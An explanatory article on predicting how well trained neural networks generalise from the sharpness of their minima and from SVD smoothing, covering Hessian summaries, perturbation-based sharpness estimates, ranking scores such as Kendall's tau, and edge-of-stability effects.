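# Predicting how well a trained neural network generalises from the sharpness of its minimum and from SVD smoothing of its weights

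## What is predicted, from what information, and how a predictor is scored

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. Generalisation is how well the trained network performs on examples outside that set. A modern network often has enough weights to fit every training example exactly, so a good fit on the training set is weak evidence of good performance elsewhere. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of image classifiers to more than 99% accuracy on their training images, but the classifiers' error rates on new images still differed widely.

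The straightforward way to measure how well a network generalises is to test it on held-out examples. Two other methods instead predict this from the trained network and its training data. The first measures sharpness, which is how much a small change to the trained weights raises the average loss on the training examples. The second, SVD smoothing, keeps only the strongest components of each weight matrix and measures how much of the training accuracy remains. The reasoning behind both is that a network that still fits its training data after either change has probably learned something simple, and simple solutions tend to carry over to new data.

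### Loss, error and the gap between them

The training loss is the average, over the training examples, of a penalty for bad answers. In classification the usual penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A cross-entropy of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 99%. The test loss is the same average over examples from the same source that were not used in training. The error is the share of examples that the network gets wrong. The generalisation gap is either the test loss minus the training loss or the test error minus the training error, depending on the paper. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts losses, while Jiang and colleagues subtract errors. The two gaps can change differently, because a network that grows more confident in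 its mistakes has a rising test loss but an unchanged test error.

Predicting the gap is also a different task from predicting test error, which equals training error plus the gap. Suppose network A has a training error of 0% and a test error of 10%, and network B has 8% and 12%. B has the smaller gap, 4 points against 10, but the higher test error. Choosing the network with the smaller predicted gap would therefore select the worse network, even if the measure ranked gaps perfectly.

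Most large studies avoid this difficulty by design. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, train every network to zero training error, so the gap equals the test error. Jiang and colleagues stop training when the cross-entropy reaches 0.01 and discard the networks that never reach it, which are fewer than 5%. They had noticed that if training stops after a fixed number of steps, some networks fit the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone becomes a good predictor. For the same reason they left out data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Augmented networks often fail to reach the required loss and also tend to generalise better, so any measure that merely reflected the training loss would appear to predict generalisation.

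These controls are sensible, but they limit what the published scores cover. Anyone comparing networks with different training errors, or networks trained with augmentation, has to add the training error to the predicted gap and cannot assume that the published scores still hold.

### Three levels of access

Predictors differ in the information they require. Data-free predictors require the least, since they use only the network's weights. One example is a norm of the weight matrices, which measures their overall size. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) argue for data-free predictors because people who use publicly available pre-trained networks have no regular access to the training data, the test data or the settings of the training run.

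With the weights and the training data, one can run the network and compute, for instance, its margin, which is how far its score for the correct class exceeds its highest score for any other class. One can also disturb the weights and measure the change in training loss, or simplify them and measure the change in training accuracy. Sharpness and SVD smoothing are therefore data-dependent measures. Jiang and colleagues limit a complexity measure to the trained network, the optimiser and the training data, with no validation set. At the remaining level, one has held-out data and can measure the test error directly.

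Some measures need more information than the final weights. Those that compute how far the weights moved during training also need the initial weights. Others need a record of the run, such as the number of steps it took to reach a given loss. Dziugaite and colleagues divide every measure by the square root of the number of training examples, so even their norms require that number.

When two measures are about equally precise, Dziugaite and colleagues prefer the one that uses less information, because it amounts to a more general theory. They place held-out data at the other extreme. It gives a precise estimate of the error but explains nothing, because the estimate depends on every detail of the particular weights and data. Their preference applies to scientific explanation, whereas someone who only has to choose one of five networks needs the precise estimate.

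### The held-out baseline

The baseline for any other predictor is the accuracy measured on held-out examples. If a network's true accuracy is p and it is tested on n such examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.3 with 10,000.

Comparing two networks on the same held-out examples is usually more precise still, because only the examples that one network gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up 5% of the examples and the networks are about equally good, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(0.05/n), or 0.7 points with 1,000 examples and 0.22 with 10,000. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, setting aside 1,000 images removes 2% of the training set, and evaluating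 a network on them takes one pass. Measuring sharpness takes many passes over training data, and the result may or may not correlate with test error.

So there must be a reason to use a data-dependent measure. Labelled examples may be so scarce that all of them are needed for training, or earlier rounds of selection may have used the held-out set so heavily that its results are no longer reliable. The goal may also be to understand why some networks generalise. Without a reason like these, testing on 1,000 held-out examples is better.

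Test noise also limits how well a predictor can be checked, because the order of two networks' generalisation gaps must itself be estimated from test data. Dziugaite and colleagues handle this with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. If two networks' measured gaps differ by 2ε on a test set of m examples, the measured order is the true order with probability at least (1 − 2e^(−2mε²))². They keep a pair only when this bound exceeds one half. With their 10,000 test images, this excludes every pair whose measured gaps differ by less than about 2 percentage points. The rule is strict because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, but it keeps pairs whose measured order may be little better than chance out of the scores.

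### Flat and sharp minima

Training adjusts a network's weights to reach a minimum of the loss, where no small change to the weights lowers it further. A network has many minima, and the idea that the loss around them matters goes back to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their conference paper *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) introduced the idea, and *Flat Minima* (1997) developed it at length. They define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays approximately constant. At a sharp minimum, a small change to the weights raises the error noticeably.

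Their argument that flat minima should generalise uses information theory. At a sharp minimum the weights need high precision, because rounding them would ruin the fit, whereas at a flat one many weights can be rounded coarsely and so take fewer bits to write down. The minimum description length principle favours the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data. By that principle, a network with a short description is simple and less likely to have fitted noise.

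Hochreiter and Schmidhuber formalise this by placing a box in weight space around a set of weights with tolerable training error, with its edges parallel to the weight axes. Each weight gets the largest half-width Δw such that, anywhere inside the box, the network's outputs on the training inputs change by no more than a fixed small amount. The number of bits needed to specify the weights is then, up to a constant, the sum of −log Δw over all weights, so a larger box means a shorter description. For example, suppose a weight may lie anywhere in an interval of length 16. One can specify it by halving the interval repeatedly, using one bit each time to record which half contains the weight, until the remaining piece fits inside the tolerated range. This takes at most four bits if the half-width is 1, and at most ten if it is 1/64.

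They turned the idea into a training method, flat minimum search, which minimises the training error plus a penalty for small boxes. One test used a toy problem so noisy that no method can get below 9.27% error. In each of ten pairs, two networks started from identical weights and learned from 200 training examples, one with ordinary training and the other with flat minimum search. The networks with ordinary training ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above the best possible error, and those with flat minimum search ended between 0.00 and 0.25 above it.

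That is a clear success, but for a training method on a very small problem. It does not show that flatness will rank networks that came out of ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues stress that a quantity can be useful to penalise during training and still be a poor way to compare networks afterwards. Their example is weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights and often improves test performance. Yet in many networks one can multiply the weights of one layer by a constant and divide those of the next by the same constant, which can greatly change the total size of the weights without changing the network's outputs.

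The modern definition of sharpness also differs slightly from the 1997 one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured how much the outputs change when the weights are perturbed, which requires training inputs but no labels. Later work mostly measures how much the training loss rises. For a network that fits its data closely, the two usually agree, because small changes in the outputs barely change the loss.

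### The Hessian and the singular values

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, is the standard description of how the loss curves around a minimum. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. At a minimum the slopes are zero, so a small change v in the weights raises the loss by about ½ vᵀHv. The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each one is the curvature in that direction. A step of length r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr². The largest eigenvalue therefore determines the worst-case sharpness for small steps. The sum of the eigenvalues, called the trace, determines the average-case sharpness, because random noise of standard deviation σ on every weight raises the loss on average by about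 ½σ² times the trace.

These two summaries can rank the same networks in opposite orders, so "sharpness" is ambiguous unless the summary is named. Suppose two networks have 1,000 weights each, and the first has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero, while the second has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1. A step of length 0.1 can raise the loss of the first by 0.5 but that of the second by only 0.005. Noise of standard deviation 0.01 on every weight raises the loss of the first by 0.005 on average and that of the second by 0.05.

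Singular values are computed from a single weight matrix, without using the loss. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and Σ carries the singular values, non-negative numbers in descending order, on its diagonal. W turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. Keeping the k largest singular values and setting the others to zero gives the truncated SVD. Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that no other matrix of rank k is closer to W, with distance measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, keeping only the first leaves an error of √(3² + 1²), about 3.2, in a matrix whose size by the same measure is √110, about 10.5. Truncation can also reduce storage. A 512 × 512 matrix has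 262,144 entries, while its truncated SVD at rank 50 takes 51,250 numbers.

Computing singular values requires only the weights, while computing the Hessian also requires the loss and therefore the data. SVD smoothing uses data only in its second step, which measures how much training accuracy the smoothed network retains.

### Kendall's tau

Studies score a measure by comparing its values with the test errors of a collection of trained networks. Many measures come from theoretical upper bounds on the error, and most of these bounds are too loose for their numerical values to be useful. A loose bound may still rank networks correctly, so studies mostly compare rankings, usually with Kendall's tau.

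Tau compares how the measure and the test error order every possible pair of networks. A pair is concordant if the network with the larger measure also has the larger test error, and discordant if it has the smaller test error. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 when the two orderings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.4 means 70% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

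Tau depends only on how a measure ranks the networks, so a measure, its logarithm and its square all have the same tau. Tau also gives a pair of networks 0.1 points apart the same weight as a pair 10 points apart, although a user choosing between networks cares far more about the second pair.

### Simpson's paradox

A single tau over a mixed collection of networks can be badly misleading because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds across a whole data set disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up. Martin and Mahoney found this in the networks of a public contest on predicting generalisation, when they were grouped by depth, the number of layers. In an invented example with six networks, three are shallow and three are deep, and networks of the same depth differ only in learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes.

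| Network | Learning rate | Measure | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | low | 1 | 12 |
| Shallow | medium | 2 | 11 |
| Shallow | high | 3 | 10 |
| Deep | low | 4 | 18 |
| Deep | medium | 5 | 17 |
| Deep | high | 6 | 16 |

Among the shallow networks, a larger measure goes with a smaller error in all three pairs, so tau is −1, and the same is true among the deep ones. Pooling all six networks gives 15 pairs. The 6 pairs within a depth are discordant, and the 9 pairs that cross from shallow to deep are concordant, because every deep network has both a larger measure and a larger error than every shallow one. Pooled tau is therefore (9 − 6)/15 = +0.2. This is a weak positive relation, but anyone who used the measure to choose a learning rate at fixed depth would pick the worst network each time.

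Pooled tau becomes more misleading as more groups are added. With four depths that follow the same pattern, 54 of the 66 pairs are concordant, so pooled tau rises to 0.64 while tau within every depth remains −1. Pooling can also make a good measure look bad. If the shallow networks had measures 4, 5, 6 and errors 10, 11, 12, and the deep ones had measures 1, 2, 3 and errors 16, 17, 18, the measure would rank the networks perfectly within each depth but have a pooled tau of −0.2.

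Jiang and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem. In their collection, a measure that ordered networks of different depth perfectly and networks of equal depth at random would reach a tau of 0.362, even though it would contain no information beyond the number of layers.

### Scores that control for the settings

Their remedy is the granulated score. Jiang and colleagues vary seven hyperparameters, which are settings a person chooses before training, such as depth, learning rate or batch size. Each has three options, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. To score a measure on learning rate, they take three networks that differ only in learning rate and compute tau for those three. They repeat this for all 729 combinations of the other six hyperparameters and average the results. They do the same for each hyperparameter, and the granulated score is the mean of the seven averages. For the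 measure that reflects only depth, six of these averages are close to zero, so its score cannot much exceed one seventh. Jiang and colleagues put it at 0.11.

The seven separate averages are often more useful than their mean, and each can be compared with a simple baseline. For each hyperparameter, Jiang and colleagues also scored the usual rule of thumb, such as "more dropout, smaller gap" (dropout randomly switches off units during training). These rules give a tau of 0.97 on dropout, 0.91 on depth and 0.73 on learning rate, but only 0.17 on width, the number of units per layer. A measure that averages 0.7 on learning rate therefore does no better than the rule based on learning rate alone.

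They supply a second standard, a noisy oracle, which is the true gap plus random noise of a chosen size. It is comparable to the held-out baseline because testing on a limited number of examples also gives a noisy estimate of the true gap. The second column below converts the noise into a number of held-out examples, using the standard-error formula at 90% accuracy.

| Noise on the true gap (points) | Held-out examples with about the same noise | Tau over all networks | Granulated score |
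|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 225 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The conversion is rough because the networks did not all have 90% accuracy, but it suggests that a measure with a tau of 0.44 on this collection orders the networks only about as well as a test on a few dozen images would.

The granulated score can hide consistent but opposite relations by averaging them. In the six invented networks, the measure scores −1 on learning rate at both depths. It scores +1 on depth at every learning rate, since the deep network always has the larger measure and the larger error. The mean is 0, which wrongly suggests that the measure has no relation to error.

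Jiang and colleagues add a test, adapted from research on causal inference, of whether a measure and the generalisation gap are still related once the hyperparameters that might drive both are known. For each pair of networks, they record which has the larger measure and which has the larger gap. They then condition on some of the pair's hyperparameters, such as both depths, and calculate the conditional entropy, which is the remaining uncertainty about which network has the larger gap. The conditional mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when one also learns which network has the larger measure. Dividing the conditional mutual information by the conditional entropy gives a score from 0, where the measure adds no information beyond the hyperparameters, to 1, where it determines which network has the larger gap. They compute this score for every choice of at most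 two hyperparameters and keep the smallest, so a measure that merely stands in for depth scores zero.

This score ignores direction. Among the invented networks, once both depths are known, the measure always puts the errors in the wrong order, which still determines the order completely, so the normalised information is 1. With no hyperparameter known it is only about 0.03, and because the score keeps the smallest value, the measure scores low here. That rule does not always give a low score to a measure that ranks networks in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues report that a measure built from the largest singular values of the layers obtained more conditional mutual information than the other norm-based measures they compared, although its tau was −0.54. One should therefore read this score only next to a signed one such as tau.

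Dziugaite and colleagues also object that when only two hyperparameters are known, the others can still influence both the measure and the gap. Fixing all seven would not help, because the measure and the gap would then have no uncertainty left to explain. Their other objection is that the calculation averages over the values of the known hyperparameters, so successes at some values can hide failures at others.

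They propose scoring a measure by its worst result instead of its average. They trained ten networks from different random starting points at each of 1,000 settings. They call two settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as depth 2 and depth 3, an environment. Pairing each of the ten networks from one setting with each of the ten from the other gives 100 pairs. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose generalisation gaps clearly differ. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error over all environments. For the invented measure it is 1, and the environments responsible are easy to identify. They are the ones that change only the learning rate.

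The reasoning is that a theory of generalisation ought to hold throughout the range it claims to cover. In practice, the score could not rank the 24 measures that Dziugaite and colleagues studied, because each was wrong every time in at least one environment and so had a robust sign-error of 1. They therefore also give the 90th percentile of the sign-errors and split the environments by the hyperparameter that changes. This is probably the form to copy. It can show, for instance, that a measure handles changes in training-set size but fails on changes in depth. That failure doesn't matter to a user who will vary only training-set size. Filtering for noise matters too, since only 328 of the 4,000 environments that changed the width alone had differences in gap large enough to count. *Position* (2025) makes a similar complaint, calling many generalisation measures fragile, and scores each one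 separately on six pairings of data set and architecture.

All of these scores take one number per network. A predictor made of two numbers, such as sharpness and a norm of the weights, needs either a formula to combine them or a score that works without one. Cheng and colleagues use a score that needs no formula, the Pareto contradiction rate. They consider only pairs in which one network is lower on both numbers, and count how often that network has the larger gap. For a single number without ties, the rate is (1 − τ)/2, the share of pairs in the wrong order. With two numbers, the rate leaves out pairs on which they disagree. If sharpness and the norm agree on 30 pairs out of 100 and 3 of those are in the wrong order, the rate is 10%, which is misleadingly low because the predictor does not rank the other 70 pairs.

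## Computing sharpness from the training data

All of these scores start from one value per network, and at least four measures of sharpness can supply it. The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian describe only the effect of very small changes to the weights. Worst-case and average-case sharpness compare the training loss before and after changes of a chosen size. In their unadjusted form, all four measures apply the same scale of change to every weight, regardless of the weight's size. In the formulas below, w is the vector of trained weights, L(w) is the average training loss and d is the number of weights.

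### Two minima in opposite orders

Suppose networks A and B each have two weights and are at a minimum of an exactly quadratic loss. The Hessian of A is diag(10, 1), the matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the Hessian of B is diag(6, 6). If the radius ρ and the noise scale σ are both 0.1, then ½ρ², which multiplies the largest eigenvalue, and ½σ², which multiplies the trace, are both 0.005.

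| | Network A, diag(10, 1) | Network B, diag(6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 10 | 6 |
| Trace | 11 | 12 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average-case sharpness | 0.055 | 0.06 |

B is flatter than A by worst-case sharpness but sharper by average-case sharpness. Both calculations are correct, so only a comparison with test results can show which ranking is useful.

A's average-case value also exceeds its worst-case value, because the two disturbances have different lengths. Noise of standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a typical length of σ√d, here 0.14, so it often lands outside the ball of radius ρ = 0.1. With a million weights, σ = 0.01 gives a length of about 10. Setting σ = ρ/√d makes the lengths match. The average-case values then halve to 0.0275 and 0.03, and the two measures still give different orders.

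### The largest eigenvalue and the trace

A network with a million weights has a Hessian H with 10¹² entries, too many to store. Both summaries need only the product of H with a chosen vector v, which can be computed without forming H. If g is the gradient of the loss, then differentiating the single number gᵀv with respect to the weights gives Hv. For network A, the gradient at weights (x, y) is (10x, y). With v = (1, 2), gᵀv is 10x + 2y, and its gradient is (10, 2), which equals Hv. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), who describe the *PyHessian* software library for these calculations, note that computing Hv takes as much computation as one backpropagation, the backward pass that computes a gradient.

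Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue from such products:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Hv and record the estimate λ = vᵀHv.
3. Replace v by Hv divided by its length, and return to step 2 until λ stops changing.

For network A, a start with equal parts in both directions gives 5.5, then 9.91, then 9.999. Each product multiplies the size of the rest of v, relative to the part along the top eigenvector, by the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first. Stopping too early gives a value that is too low. Power iteration also converges to the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, so at weights that are not a minimum it can return a large negative number. Lanczos iteration uses the same products but keeps all the vectors and finds the largest curvature among their combinations. From the same start and with the same number of products, it always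 gets at least as close to the largest eigenvalue as power iteration.

For the trace, Hutchinson's method draws a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and computes vᵀHv. The average over many draws approaches the trace, because the random signs cancel the off-diagonal entries of H. For the diagonal matrices above, a single draw is exact. Rotating network A's valley by 45 degrees gives a Hessian with 5.5 on the diagonal and 4.5 off it. The eigenvalues are still 10 and 1, but each draw now gives either 20 or 2. The standard error after P draws is 9/√P, so 100 draws leave an error of 0.9, too large to distinguish a trace of 11 from one of 12. Large networks usually need fewer draws, because each draw averages over many directions. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) divides the trace by the number of weights, which gives the mean curvature per weight and allows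 comparison between models of different sizes.

Yao and colleagues warn that in a network with millions of weights, the top eigenvalues may give little information about the rest of the landscape. So they also estimate the distribution of all eigenvalues by running Lanczos iteration from several random vectors and combining the results.

### Average-case sharpness

Average-case sharpness is the mean of L(w + σε) − L(w), where ε holds one standard normal number per weight. It can be estimated by measuring the loss at the trained weights, adding noise σε to a copy of them, measuring the loss again on the same examples, and repeating with fresh noise. The estimate is the mean increase in loss, and the spread of the increases gives its standard error.

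The number of draws needed depends on how many directions the curvature is spread across. At network A, a single draw raises the loss by 0.055 on average with a standard deviation of 0.071, and telling A from B reliably would take about 1,400 draws for each network. If a network had 1,000 equal eigenvalues, the standard deviation of a single draw would be only 4.5% of the mean, and 15 draws would bring the error close to 1%. Liu and Gurevych (2024) used 15 draws with a noise scale of 0.01 in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, and they say they did not use more in order to limit computation. Fifteen draws is reasonable only if the standard error is small compared with the differences between networks.

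Drawing the noise in pairs, ε and −ε, improves the estimate without extra computation. Any slope remaining at the trained weights raises the loss for one member of the pair and lowers it equally for the other, so its effect cancels in the pair's average.

Some studies divide the rise by σ², so that values at different noise scales are comparable. This brings in a factor of two that is easy to miss. The "finite-scale trace" of Cheng and colleagues tends to half the Hessian trace as σ shrinks, 5.5 for network A, while their finite-scale top eigenvalue tends to the full eigenvalue, 10. For the second quantity they take the direction v of length 1 that maximises L(w + σv) + L(w − σv) − 2L(w), and divide that maximum by σ². (They also scale each disturbance by the size of the weight.)

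### Worst-case sharpness

Worst-case sharpness is the largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all disturbances δ no longer than ρ. No formula gives the maximum for a real network, so one searches for it by gradient ascent:

1. Start with δ = 0, or with a tiny random δ if the gradient at w is practically zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at w + δ and move δ some distance along it.
3. If δ is now longer than ρ, shrink it to length ρ.
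4. Return to step 2 a set number of times, keep the highest loss found, and subtract L(w).

The search can fall short of the maximum but never exceed it, so its result is a lower bound. How close it gets depends on the step length and the number of steps. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) avoid tuning the step length for each model by using Auto-PGD, which adjusts it automatically. Auto-PGD was originally designed to find small changes to an input that make a classifier fail. They found that 20 steps are typically enough.

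A search with far fewer steps can rank networks in the wrong order. Training never stops exactly at a minimum, so suppose that it stopped 0.0001 away from A's minimum in the steep direction and 0.002 away in the shallow one. The gradient is then (0.001, 0.002), which points mostly along the shallow direction. One ascent step to the edge of the ball of radius 0.1 raises the loss by 0.014. A second step, along the gradient at the disturbed weights, brings the total rise to 0.048, and a third brings it to 0.050. For network B with the same offset, one step gives the final value of 0.031. A one-step search therefore wrongly ranks A as flatter than B, and adding a second step corrects the order.

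Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) found in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* that the sharpness estimate depends strongly on the number of ascent steps. They used 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps both to train image classifiers and to measure their sharpness, with 20 runs of each, and defined sharpness as the rise in error rate on a training batch.

| Ascent steps | Estimated sharpness, CIFAR-10 | Test error (%), CIFAR-10 | Estimated sharpness, CIFAR-100 | Test error (%), CIFAR-100 |
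|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 2.77 | 0.82 | 16.72 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 2.76 | 1.83 | 16.59 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 2.73 | 2.36 | 16.62 |
| 5 | 2.26 | 2.77 | 2.82 | 16.60 |

Changing the number of steps raises the sharpness estimate thirteenfold on CIFAR-10, while the test error stays the same. Networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, look almost five times as sharp as the CIFAR-10 networks with one step, but only a quarter sharper with five. The number of steps changed in both training and measurement, so the table cannot separate the two effects. It does show that a sharpness value means little unless the number of steps is also given.

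### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The one-step search is popular because it takes little enough compute to run during training, as Foret and colleagues do in sharpness-aware minimisation. This method looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. For each batch of examples, it computes the gradient g, temporarily moves the weights from w to w + ρg/‖g‖, computes the gradient there, and applies that second gradient to the original weights w. Each update therefore takes two backpropagations instead of one.

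The formula for the temporary move comes from approximating the loss near w as linear, L(w) + δᵀg, which rises fastest along g. The method also ignores how the move changes with w. Accounting for this would require Hessian-vector products, and test error got worse in the one experiment where Foret and colleagues included them. They found ρ = 0.05 to be a good default.

In one comparison, a network trained this way ended with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 1, against about 24 for the same network after ordinary training. So the method does find flatter minima by a measure other than the one it minimises. If only some networks in a collection were trained this way, a one-step measure at the same ρ is a poor way to compare them with the others, because it is very nearly the quantity that their training minimised.

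### Settings that change the number

The first choice is the size of the disturbance, which Cheng and colleagues found matters more for predicting the generalisation gap than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. A small disturbance reproduces the Hessian summaries, unless it is so small that rounding error dominates. At σ = 0.0001, the average rise in loss for network A is 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, about the smallest difference that single-precision arithmetic can represent in a loss just below 1. A very large disturbance reduces any ten-class classifier to about 10% accuracy however sharp its minimum, so the sharpness values bunch together. Andriushchenko and colleagues measure sharpness at a range of radii, and their results at the smallest radius agree well with the small-disturbance formulas.

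Doubling the perturbation size ρ shows whether a sharpness value comes from curvature or from slope. The rise in loss quadruples if curvature causes it, but only doubles if slope causes it, which means training had not reached a minimum. Slope affects worst-case sharpness more because the search for the highest loss moves uphill, whereas the slope cancels in the average-case measure. For example, with a gradient of length 0.01 and a top Hessian eigenvalue of 10, the slope adds 0.001 to the loss at ρ = 0.1 and the curvature adds 0.05. At ρ = 0.001, the slope adds 0.00001 and the curvature only half as much, so the measured sharpness mostly reflects the length of the gradient.

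The number of training examples affects the four measures differently. Using a random subset adds noise to the trace but no systematic error, whereas it makes the largest eigenvalue too high on average. Suppose one half of B's training examples has the Hessian diag(12, 0) and the other half has diag(0, 12), so the full set has diag(6, 6). Either half alone gives the correct trace of 12, but its largest eigenvalue is 12 instead of 6. Largest eigenvalues measured on subsets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. To save time, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, computed the largest eigenvalue for full-size CIFAR-10 networks on the first 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. *Momentum Streams* draws its batches once with a fixed random seed and reuses them for every model, which removes another source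 of differences.

Some studies use small subsets on purpose. Foret and colleagues define m-sharpness by finding the worst disturbance separately for each group of m examples and averaging the results over the groups. In the split example, m-sharpness is 0.06, while the full-set value is 0.03. Foret and colleagues found that m-sharpness predicted generalisation gaps better as m shrank. Andriushchenko and colleagues use m = 256. Like the number of ascent steps, m should be reported with any sharpness value.

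One can measure sharpness by the rise in loss or the drop in accuracy after disturbing the weights. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it stays constant until a disturbance changes the network's prediction for some example, and with 1,000 examples it moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points. Many networks will therefore tie at zero under small disturbances. Loss responds to even the smallest disturbance, so it is better for gradient ascent and the only option for Hessians. However, it also depends on how confident the network is.

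That dependence is the reason to train all networks to the same loss before comparing them. For a two-class network with cross-entropy loss, Cohen and colleagues show that the curvature from each example contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. At a loss of 0.1 this factor is 0.086, and at a loss of 0.01 it is 0.0099, almost nine times smaller. Late in training, a network can raise its confidence by scaling up its last layer, which drives the factor towards zero without changing any predictions. In their experiments, the largest eigenvalue fell at the end of training for this reason, even though the rest of the curvature kept growing. If networks are stopped at different losses, the longest-trained ones will look flattest. This problem is visible in a plot of sharpness against training loss, where the points fall close to one line. When the losses cannot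 be made equal, Andriushchenko and colleagues also measure sharpness after dividing the outputs for each input by their standard deviation across the classes, which removes the effect of scaling the last layer.

If a network uses batch normalisation, its measured sharpness also depends on whether it runs in training or evaluation mode. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance, which come from the current batch in training mode and from stored averages in evaluation mode. In evaluation mode the stored averages no longer fit the disturbed weights, and the mismatch adds to the rise in loss. In training mode the layer corrects part of the disturbance, and the result depends on the batch size. Evaluation mode measures the network as people will use it, but treating all networks alike matters more. Cohen and colleagues kept training-mode statistics and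 split the data into fixed groups of 1,000 images, so that the loss stayed a well-defined function of the weights. A common mistake is to overwrite the stored averages while measuring in training mode. It can be detected by testing the undisturbed network in evaluation mode before and after the measurement, because the two losses will differ.

Comparing the sharpness of networks with and without batch normalisation is risky in any mode. When Yao and colleagues removed it from residual networks, a standard type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, the Hessian trace fell in the network with 20 layers but rose in those with 32 and 38. Foret and colleagues computed Hessian eigenvalues only for networks without batch normalisation, because it tends to make the Hessian harder to interpret.

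Dropout should be off. Otherwise L(w) and L(w + δ) use different random sets of active units, so their difference contains noise unrelated to δ. Running the whole procedure with δ = 0 tests for this, and the result must be exactly zero. Average-case sharpness can be negative when the weights are not at a minimum, but worst-case sharpness cannot, because the ball includes the undisturbed weights. A negative worst-case value therefore means that the two losses came from different examples or random states, or that the search kept its last loss instead of its highest.

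Augmentation should also be off during the measurement, even if training used it. Andriushchenko and colleagues always measure on the same unaltered training images and compare only networks with the same architecture and training set, so that all of them share one loss surface. A network trained on augmented images sits near a minimum of a slightly different loss, so the loss on the unaltered images may have a slope at that point, which the doubling test will detect.

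### The learning rate inside the largest eigenvalue

Another problem with the largest eigenvalue is that it settles near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, when a network is trained by full-batch gradient descent. This method computes each step from the whole training set.

For a single weight with curvature a, at distance x from the minimum, the slope is ax. A gradient descent step with learning rate η therefore moves the weight by −ηax and leaves it at (1 − ηa)x. If a is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1 and the distance shrinks. If a is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, and the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum, farther each time. With a = 20, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8 and one of 0.11 gives −1.2. With many weights, the same holds along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so descent is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is below 2/η.

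This explains why gradient descent cannot settle where the largest eigenvalue is above 2/η. Experiments show that it also ends up close to that limit. Cohen and colleagues observed that the largest eigenvalue keeps rising during training until it passes 2/η. The weights then begin to oscillate along the steepest direction and the loss jumps up and down, but training does not collapse. The eigenvalue hovers at or just above 2/η while the loss continues to fall over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (Yoo, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a proposed mechanism. As the oscillation grows, higher-order terms of the loss become significant and push the weights towards lower curvature, which damps the oscillation until the curvature starts to rise again. It is less clear why the curvature rises in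 the first place.

Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of η = 2/200 until the eigenvalue reached 200. When they cut η to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, the eigenvalue began to rise at once and stopped near 300. Momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, also changes the limit at which the eigenvalue stops rising. By their formulas, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a limit of 200 without momentum, 380 with Polyak momentum of 0.9 and about 136 with Nesterov momentum of 0.9.

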